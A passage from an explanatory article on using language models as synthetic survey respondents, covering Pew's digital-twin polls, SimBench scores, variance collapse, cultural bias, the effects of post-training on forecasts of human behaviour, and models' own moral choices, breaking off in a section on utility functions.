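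The twins also gave more correct answers and expressed more certainty than the panelists. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of the panelists. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", panelists chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, even though the model's instructions said that not knowing was realistic.

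Over the three polls, all simulated with Opus, Pew Research Center found an average error of 12.4 points for the public as a whole, but 16.1 for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. One clue to the Republican figure is Trump's approval rating, which the twins put at 46% in both January and April, while the real figure fell from 37% to 34% (Pew Research Center, *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, 2026). Nearly all of that error came from Republicans and people who lean Republican. Their real approval was 72% and then 69%, while the twins stayed at 88%. Pew had last measured overall approval as high as 46% in early 2025. The twins' answers may therefore reflect how Republicans felt at the start of Trump's second term and not how their views have changed since.

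The researchers warn that newer models and better methods could produce smaller errors. Their simulations of the January poll ran in March and April 2026, so they don't cover models released since. One later study gives little reason to expect smaller errors from better methods. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises work by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey about plant-based meat over three weeks with real people and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. With the simplest way of generating respondents, the results passed 59% of the tests for week-to-week consistency. Creating a varied set of characters and then expanding it raised this to 86%, almost the same as the human samples' 87%. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. A client who reran such a survey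 to check it would get the same wrong answer again. The study covers only one consumer topic, though, and results may differ for political or moral questions.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Pew's average error is easy to read, but it depends on how many answer options a question has, and it doesn't measure how much better the model did than guesswork. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score that measures this improvement. The benchmark combines 20 existing datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and must predict the share of the group that picks each option. Assistants state the percentages in words, while for base models the researchers used the probability the model gave each option.

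The score relies on the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. The basic formula compares the model's distance from the human answers, P, with that of a uniform distribution, U, which gives every option the same share:

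S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0. Suppose people divide 70/20/10 over three options and the model predicts 90/10/0. The model's distance from the human answers is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.20. The even split's distance is ½ × (0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233) = 0.367. The model's score is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.367), or about 45. A model that put everyone on the first option would still score 18, so a positive score does not mean the model has predicted any disagreement.

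This formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. The benchmark instead divides by the distance between the human answers and an even split, averaged over the whole dataset. The prediction above would score 20 in a dataset where that average is 0.25, and 60 in one where it is 0.50. Scores for single questions are therefore hard to interpret, but the average over thousands of questions is more informative.

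Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, meaning it closed about two-fifths of the gap between an even split across the answers and how people actually answered. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. All 45 date from mid-2025 or earlier. There is reason to expect higher scores from later models, because scores rose steadily with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Giving a model more time to reason did not help. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, perhaps because people answer many of these questions without much thought.

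Models predicted stated opinions better than choices, such as which gamble people take or whom they would save in a moral dilemma. On tests of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that people split evenly among the answers. Hu and colleagues found that post-training improves predictions where people agree but worsens them where people are most divided.

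### Why synthetic answers vary too little

Part of the missing disagreement follows from what it means to make a good guess. Write Y for a person's answer and X for the profile that the model receives. The law of total variance splits the variance of the answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The variance in a population's answers combines the variation between the average answers of people with different profiles and the disagreement among people who share a profile. Suppose the profile explains 30% of the variance, and every synthetic respondent gives the best guess for its profile. Respondents with the same profile then all answer alike, so the sample has only 30% of the real variance. Its standard deviation, the more common measure of spread, is √0.30, or about 55%, of the real one. This loss is called variance collapse, and it occurs even though every guess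 is as good as it can be and the overall average is exactly right.

Drawing each answer at random, in the proportions in which real people with that profile give it, restores the full variance but makes the guesses about individuals worse. The best guess has an average squared error equal to 70% of the variance of Y, and a random draw has twice that, 140%. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the sample should be accurate about each person or about the whole population.

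Lam and colleagues found an extreme loss of variation in GPT-5.4's answers for Singapore. Over 27 questions about immigration and morality, the synthetic answers kept on average only about 24% of the real standard deviation. Squaring each question's ratio before averaging shows that they kept roughly a tenth of the variance. On eight questions, the synthetic answers did not vary at all. Practically every synthetic Singaporean said that theft, bribery and wife-beating are never justifiable, while real answers had standard deviations of more than a point. The model reproduced averages better than spread, missing them by about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

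Ordinary statistical models also narrow the range of answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 election survey from Taiwan to compare three open language models with a random forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees. The forest learned from about 960 respondents at a time and predicted the answers of the rest. Each model received five demographic facts about a respondent and their answers to 28 questions, and predicted their answers to 14 others.

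| Method | Share of real standard deviation kept |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographic facts only | 38% |
| Random forest | 72% |
| Gemma3 27B | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85% |

Two of the language models kept more of the variation than the forest did. These results are not directly comparable with Singapore's, because the prompts in Taiwan also included the national share of each answer, which indicates how divided people are. The profiles were also much richer. A plain regression using only the demographic facts kept 38%, which is closer to GPT-5.4's 24% than to any other figure in the table. Much of the loss of variation in Singapore may therefore come from predicting people's opinions from facts that are only weakly related to them.

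Synthetic respondents also often exaggerate the differences between groups, as Pew Research Center also observes. In January 2026, the real gap between Republicans and Democrats in approval of Trump was 66 points, and among the twins it was 81. Thin profiles alone cannot explain this, because they would lead synthetic respondents to understate the disagreement within groups but get the differences between groups about right. The two errors partly cancel in the total variance, so a sample can have a realistic overall spread even when its groups are too uniform and too far apart.

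Synthetic samples can also distort the links between opinions. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions go together, first among real Singaporeans and then among synthetic ones. The two sets of measurements correlated at only 0.28 or 0.42 for immigration, depending on the prompt, and at 0.57 or 0.69 for morality. A random resample of the real respondents gave almost exactly 1. Someone using the synthetic sample to check whether people who fear crime from immigration also fear terrorism could easily reach the wrong conclusion, even if the average answer to each question were correct.

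### Whose answers come out by default

If a model has too few opinions to represent a population, it matters whose opinions they are. Early studies suggested they were American and Western. Johnson and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 tended to shift texts from other countries towards American values. In 2023, Atari and colleagues found that GPT models' answers to psychological questions most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. According to Ku and colleagues' summary, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that within the United States, models' opinions clustered around those of younger and more liberal people. Durmus and colleagues, also in 2023, measured similar gaps in representation across countries.

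These studies mostly tested how a model answers when it isn't told whom to represent. Researchers who make synthetic respondents do tell it, and an accurate model would adjust its answers to match. Current models do this to some extent, but better for some people than for others.

GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans still have a recognisable slant. On the ten-point scale, they rated divorce at 6.0 and homosexuality at 5.1, while real Singaporeans averaged 4.1 and 3.4. All of them agreed that immigrants fill important job vacancies, while real Singaporeans were divided. They were also stricter about benefits fraud, at 1.0 against 2.5, but this may have nothing to do with culture. The scale starts at 1, so a model that always gives the most common answer to such a question will produce a lower average than real people do. Lam and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues in which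 simulations of Singaporeans were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

The 2026 study of 90 societies by Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that models overestimate how strict people are about everyday norms and underestimate how much those norms differ between cultures. A model that underestimates these differences will make its largest errors in societies far from the average, whichever country's values it starts from.

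Hu and colleagues tested which group characteristics cause models difficulty by comparing five leading models' scores for the general population with their scores for specific groups on the same questions. Telling the model how religious the group was lowered the score by 9.9 points on average. Political affiliation lowered it by 5.0 points, age by 1.5 and gender by 1.2. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot. They also asked every question in English, even those from surveys in other languages.

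The results on religion and politics, including the large errors Pew found for Republicans, fit the older view that models default to secular, liberal answers. But that default does not fully explain the errors. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans from a 2012 survey. The simulated listeners liked far too many genres, and how closely a person fit the WEIRD profile explained little of the size of the error. The models also exaggerated the links between taste and gender or race, and reproduced outdated links with social class. A model can misrepresent a group by treating its members as typical Westerners or as stereotypes of their own group, and correcting one error may make the other worse.

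Language seems to matter, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the Taiwanese study, which was in Mandarin, Qwen3.5 was the most accurate of the three language models, matching 52.1% of the answers exactly, compared with 51.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Ku and colleagues suggest that this is due to Qwen3.5's stronger Chinese training data. On the central issue of Taiwanese politics, independence from or unification with China, the language models averaged only 23% exact matches, while the random forest reached 56%. That question's 11-point scale makes an exact match harder, but the forest was scored on the same scale. The language models did not capture how Taiwanese opinion on this issue is structured.

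### Simulating a particular person

A model can reproduce a population's distribution of answers even if it assigns every answer to the wrong person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) attempted the harder task of matching each individual's answers. They interviewed real people for two hours each, gave each transcript to a model, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. The model's normalised accuracy was 85%. This is the model's agreement with a person's answers divided by the person's agreement with their own answers when asked again, since people don't always answer the same way twice. If people repeated a hypothetical 80% of their answers, a normalised accuracy of 85% would mean that the model matched 0.85 × 80%, or 68%.

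Such a number should be compared with how well a model could do without knowing anything about the person. In Taiwan, giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 46.6% of the time. A regression on demographic facts reached 47.0%, so age, education and similar facts barely helped to predict an individual's answers. Given 28 of a person's other answers, the best language model beat the most common answer by 5.5 points, and the random forest beat it by 11.7. The forest had the advantage of learning from other Taiwanese respondents, while the language models were given no such examples. The language models did best on answers tied to party loyalty, getting up to 67% right.

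Lam and colleagues created synthetic Singaporeans from demographic facts alone, and these gave the same answer as their human counterparts about 40% of the time. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post on silicon sampling, Recht (2026) jokes that language models predict the same responses from all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog, a group that includes him.

Richer profiles have not solved the problem so far. Pew's twins were given 71 of each person's earlier opinions, and their totals were still off by more than ten points. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in preregistered comparisons between people and their twins. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) covers another study, which found that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.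 Park and colleagues got better results, possibly because their long interviews let people say what matters to them in their own words, but a researcher who interviews someone for two hours could also ask them the survey questions directly.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Synthetic respondents do better at predicting what changes people's answers. In a survey experiment, researchers might show a message to one random group but not to another, and measure its effect as the difference between the groups' average answers. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 preregistered experiments. According to Ku and colleagues, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.91 after adjustment.

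The method works so well here, despite its large errors in polls, probably because an effect is a difference between two averages, so errors that affect both groups equally cancel. Suppose that a message raises support for a carbon tax from 40% to 45%, and the model predicts a rise from 60% to 65%. The model overestimates support for the tax by 20 points, but it correctly predicts that the message raises support by 5 points. Variance collapse also does less harm, because only the averages matter.

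As with the moral ratings, a model's predictions can correlate highly with the real results and still be too large or too small. A high correlation would be good enough for choosing the best of ten messages, but it could mislead a campaign that wanted to know whether the best one was worth its cost.

Contamination is another worry, as it was with moral judgments, and later work has begun to address it. Recht reports that Eva Vivalt tested language models on randomised trials from the American Economic Association's registry published in 2026, and that the models' predictions were surprisingly accurate. Most models would not have been trained on the final versions of these results, although economists often circulate drafts years before publication. Hewitt and his co-authors published their findings in *Nature* in 2026.

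Recht finds silicon sampling baffling but calls language models excellent at prediction. He distinguishes a forecast, which a later event such as a vote count can confirm or refute, from a measurement of something that has no such test, such as current public opinion. Survey researchers validate their measurements partly by following careful procedures with real people. A synthetic poll has no such procedure, so it can be validated only by its agreement with human polls, yet it is of most interest when no human poll exists. Recht also asks whether Pew's online panel is reliable enough for this comparison. Panels do have errors, but a panel would have to be very poor to explain why it found 42% where the synthetic poll found 98%.

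### Pilots and corrections from real answers

Few researchers studying synthetic respondents recommend replacing people outright. Ku and colleagues consider the current accuracy too low for that, but think synthetic respondents can help with piloting questionnaires and generating hypotheses. Lam and colleagues also suggest using them to test question wording. A mistake in a pilot does little harm because real people will answer the final survey. The main risk is that researchers drop a question because the synthetic respondents all gave the same answer, when real people would have disagreed.

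Ku and colleagues consider it most promising to combine synthetic answers with a smaller human sample. A standard correction from survey statistics shows how this can work. The researcher generates twins for a large group, interviews a random part of it, and computes

corrected average = twins' average in the whole group + (people's average − their twins' average among those interviewed).

Suppose that 60% of 10,000 twins support a policy. Among the 500 people who were also interviewed, 50% support it, while 58% of their twins do. The twins overstate support by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 52%. On average, this correction removes any bias in the twins, as long as the interviewed people are a random sample and answer the same question at about the same time.

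The condition about time is serious. Pew's January poll showed that the twins overstated Trump's approval by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from their April estimate of 46% gives 37%, which is much closer to the real figure of 34%. But real people had already given the 37% figure in January, so the twins added nothing to it.

The better the twins predict individuals, the fewer interviews are needed. If their answers are best guesses that capture 30% of the variance in people's answers, as in the earlier example, and there are far more twins than interviews, the variance of the corrected estimate is 70% of what it would be without the twins. About 700 interviews then give the same precision as 1,000 without twins. With profiles as uninformative as the demographic facts in Taiwan, the twins would barely reduce the number of interviews needed.

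## How does later training change a model's picture of people?

Most of the synthetic respondents described so far came from assistants, which developers had trained to give answers that people approve of. That is a different task from forecasting what people will say or do. Comparisons between assistants and their base models show that this training makes forecasts worse in some situations and better in others.

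### Approved answers and accurate forecasts

Suppose a player in a bargaining game can accept $20 of a $100 pot or reject the offer and leave everyone with nothing. Some people accept, while others reject the offer as insulting. If 60% of the people in the training text reject such offers, a base model scores best by giving rejection a 60% probability.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. In the next stage, preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developers make the preferred kind more probable. A rater who compares a reply that accepts the $20 with one that rejects it is judging which reply is better, not estimating how many people would really accept.

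Preference optimisation also tends to concentrate a model on one answer. Each answer x gets a reward r(x), estimated from the raters' comparisons, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point to a known result about the best a model can do under these rules. Its final probabilities are proportional to

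π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 62% of raters prefer the reply that accepts the $20. Under the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards, its reward is then about 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of accepting rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which takes the model from 40% acceptance to 99%. A mild preference among raters has become near-unanimity in the model. With β at 0.5, acceptance would rise only to 64%, so the size of the effect depends on a setting that developers choose. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who call the effect preference collapse. Preventing it would take a penalty that favours variety in the answers.

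Even without rewards, supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers if the example replies all come from writers with a similar style and outlook. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the combined effect of post-training on one model, Qwen3-14B, by drawing ten answers to each of 200 questions. The base version gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the post-trained version gave 3.58. The test grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two phrasings of the same opinion could count as different answers. The questions came from Lin and colleagues' collection about popular errors, where giving the same answer every time is often desirable.

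Signs of a similar effect on moral questions appeared early. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, describe a survey they ran with colleagues in May 2023, in which 28 models answered about 1,400 dilemmas. Half had an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. The other half did not, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother in constant pain who asks to die. The researchers worded each question in six ways and asked it repeatedly to see how often a model picked each option. Where there was no obvious answer, most models picked each option about half the time. But four large commercial models that had been trained extensively on human preferences answered confidently and consistently, and their answers were similar. These four were also large, so the comparison could only suggest that preference training was the cause.

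### Predicting people in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared models more directly, using 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. They tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to trust the description. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The fourth kind, matrix games, consisted of ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate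 but favour different outcomes. The people were playing against language models but did not know this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and its history up to a human decision, then read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next tokens, such as "accept" and "reject". If a model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, for example, it forecast a 60% chance of acceptance (0.54/0.90). A model's score was the correlation between its forecasts and what people did. The researchers excluded a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models scored below 0.3. This left 235 comparisons, and the base model scored higher in 213. The table also shows two further tests, described below, in which people made a single decision.

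| Task | Base model more accurate | Post-trained model more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The format of the prompts does not explain base models' lead in repeated games. In the main test, each model got its usual format, which is plain text for base models and chat, with markers that show who is speaking, for post-trained models. When both got plain text, base models won 5.0 times as often as post-trained ones. When both got the chat format, which base models had not been trained on, they won 5.3 times as often. The wording of the prompts also mattered little. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the prompt, one of which told the model to predict what a human would do.

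The differences were often large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the matrix games. The 235 comparisons are not independent, because the same pair can appear in several games and 97 involve the Qwen family. But the result doesn't depend on Qwen, since base models also did better in most comparisons in each of the other six large families.

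Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history to take into account. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on 2,416 one-shot matrix games and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. In the repeated games, post-trained models led in the first round, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models led in the same three games by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that base models have no advantage until a history builds up than that they start at a disadvantage.

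Shapira and colleagues explain this as a normative bias, meaning that post-trained models predict behaviour people endorse rather than what people do. This explanation fits the repeated games well. A player whose partner has cheated twice may retaliate in a way that few raters would recommend, and a base model's training text includes many stories of people doing so.

This explanation fits the one-shot games less well, because "normative" has a different meaning there. Post-trained models' forecasts were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models, and people's choices correlated with it at 0.62. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while raters are presumed to reward cooperation.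 Post-training may instead make models better at textbook problems, a possibility Shapira and colleagues allow for because one-shot games are common in training text.

### Why SimBench seems to show the opposite

On SimBench, Hu and colleagues' test of how well models predict a group's answers, large models scored higher after post-training. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 16.6 (predicting an even split across the answers scores 0). In all five pairs of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the post-trained model scored lower than the base model.

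Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how divided people were, and calculated the average gain from post-training across 13 pairs of models. They measured division by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly. The gain was as high as 40 points where people agreed most. It shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question), and became a loss above that.

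A regression by Hu and colleagues suggests why the average effect is still positive. They estimate that the narrower spread of post-trained models' answers lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points, while everything else about post-training, probably including a better grasp of instructions, raised them by 6.5. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the spread of the answers and the score.

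Part of the apparent conflict with the game results comes from how the two studies obtained their forecasts. Shapira and colleagues read token probabilities from both base and post-trained models. Hu and colleagues did this for base models but had post-trained models state percentages. When they also tried token probabilities on post-trained models, every model they tested scored much lower, in many cases far below zero.

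An assistant's token probabilities show how it is likely to answer for itself. An assistant that would nearly always reject the $20 may still estimate, when asked, that 40% of people would accept it. Shapira and colleagues may therefore underestimate how well post-trained models can predict people. Their prompt about predicting a human does not settle this, because they still took the forecast from the probability of a single decision word. A better test would ask the assistants, at each point in a game, what percentage of people would accept. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of getting survey answers from ten open post-trained models and found that the method strongly affected how well the answers matched those of individual people.

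The method of drawing answers cannot explain why post-trained models won on one-shot games and lotteries, where Shapira and colleagues also used token probabilities. But they scored models by correlation, which does not penalise overconfidence as SimBench's score does. Suppose that 55%, 65% and 75% of people choose the first lottery in three problems, and a model forecasts 80%, 95% and 99%. The correlation is 0.95, but the forecasts are off by 26 points on average, while guessing 50% every time would be off by 15. SimBench's basic formula would score these forecasts at about −76. SimBench also consists entirely of single questions, so it resembles the one-shot games more than ten rounds of bargaining.

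It is also unclear whether rewards cause most of the damage. Hu and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a family of open models, at several stages of training, and the table shows the SimBench scores. The third column of scores is for models after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

| Model size (parameters) | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final version |
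|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The base scores come from token probabilities and the others from stated percentages, so only the last three columns are strictly comparable. In the two larger models, preference optimisation raised the score by 30 and 8.5 points. If it narrowed their answers, some other effect raised the score by more than the narrowing lowered it. The smallest model's score fell at every stage.

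### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages of post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They treat these stances as expressions of a model's values, although a stance on immigration is closer to a single opinion than to a value.

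Supervised fine-tuning quickly moved the models towards the stances in the example replies. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the replies on the topics tested are neutral. Training on it raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of such replies are supportive, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

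Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation then changed the models' stances very little, because the two replies in a typical comparison differ more in style than in stance. That claim seems too strong for some topics. On climate change, two of the three methods they tested raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, a larger change than Alpaca produced on immigration.

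They also created comparisons for 9,453 prompts in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive replies as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in one Llama model. When they marked the opposing replies as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model and an explicit penalty for leaving the starting model, changed support by no more than 2 points in either case. PPO could move the model further with a weaker penalty.

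The formula for reward-based training may explain why a model's starting point has a lasting effect. If two models begin with different odds of giving an answer and receive the same rewards, training multiplies both odds by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar lasting effect when they compared two families of models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*.

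They used scenes in which someone must comment on another person's work, such as a cake that deserves one star out of five, by choosing from eight phrases. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something like "not amazing". A model from psychology explains such choices by the weights a speaker gives to three aims:

total value = w₁ × informing + w₂ × being kind + w₃ × coming across as honest or kind.

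Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights as they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions gave both models a higher weight on informing, and the one that emphasises harmlessness gave both a higher weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama, regardless of the dataset or method.

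Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pre-training data may matter more than the feedback. But the developers of both models had already instruction-tuned them, so the experiment cannot show that pre-training is responsible. That earlier tuning could account for the difference, since supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances in Bhatia and colleagues' study.

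Murthy and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Christian and colleagues traced biases in the values of reward models back to the pre-trained models that developers had built them from. Reward models score answers during preference optimisation, so pre-training may influence an assistant's values through both the pre-trained model it is built from and the reward model used to train it.

### Training on people's answers instead

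Researchers who want forecasts of people can train a model on what people answered, without asking anyone to approve of the answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys, together with the answers of groups such as people living in the American South. Given a group and a question, the model assigns a probability to each answer option, and training reduces

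Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the group that picked option i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. This reaches zero only when the model reproduces the shares exactly, so a model gains nothing by giving a popular answer more than its real share.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. They measured errors by the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, where lower numbers are better.

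| Source of the prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model trained on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting alone closed about 27% of the gap between an even split and a fresh human sample in both tests. Training on survey answers raised this to 57% on the Pew questions and 64% on the General Social Survey. The General Social Survey result is better evidence that the method generalises, because a different organisation wrote and ran that survey. The gains also extended to groups missing from the training data. But both surveys are American, and a model trained on old polls may miss later changes of opinion, as Pew's twins did with Trump's approval rating. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate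 Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a later method that trains on a small number of real answers. Its predictions for five surveys were closer to the real distribution than those training answers were.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, did something similar with choices from psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. The experiments contained 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices, but not the instructions around them, and called the result Centaur. For participants left out of training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared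 with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that differed from its training data. One used a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and another gave participants three options instead of two. Centaur did better on logical reasoning too, which its training data did not cover, and predicted choices well in a test of moral decisions.

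Critics have questioned what this success means. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that Binz and colleagues softened their original claim when they published the final version in 2025. His objection matters less to someone who only wants forecasts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the concern that Centaur may have learned the peculiarities of its dataset, which would affect forecasts too.

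Hu and colleagues' results give this concern some support. On SimBench, which consists mostly of tasks unlike Centaur's experiments, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base Llama and 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, however, Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, scored highest at 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model and −0.2 for the post-trained version. At both sizes, the models trained on human choices did better the more people disagreed, while the ordinary post-trained versions did best where people agreed. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two kinds of training.

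## When a model chooses for itself, does it choose as people would?

Developers want assistants to give advice and make decisions as well as forecast what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares models' decisions with their forecasts using three questions about the same case: what is right, what people do, and what the model itself would do.

### Reporting a friend

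In each case, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crimes have four levels of severity. The assault, for example, ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The researchers asked "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, each received 1,296 prompts.

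On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they would report in more than 90%, but they predicted that people would report in only about half. Their predictions for people rose with the severity of the crime and fell sharply as the relationship between offender and witness got closer, while their answers about what was right and what they themselves would do changed much less. When the offender was the witness's best friend, who had broken into a home and taken the valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because friendship should not outweigh a serious crime, but that people don't report in such a case, because they are torn by loyalty.

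The models' decisions therefore followed their moral verdicts rather than their forecasts of what people would do. The reasons they gave showed the same pattern, with words about loyalty making up a larger share of the moral vocabulary in the forecasts than in the verdicts or the decisions.

It is less clear how far the models' decisions differ from people's. Four annotators rated 80 of the cases, but they judged whether someone should report the crime, so their ratings cannot confirm a forecast of what people do. People who answered the third question might also claim to be braver than their neighbours, and a model that says yes does not risk losing a best friend. The researchers suspect that post-training pushes models towards approved answers, but they tested no base models. Post-training can also distort models' forecasts of people. Whistleblowing has an unusually clear approved answer,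 so the gap may be smaller in other dilemmas.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A model with stable preferences would make consistent choices across unrelated subjects, which a single dilemma cannot test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order.

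They then looked for a utility function that reproduced the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μx and a variance σx², which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

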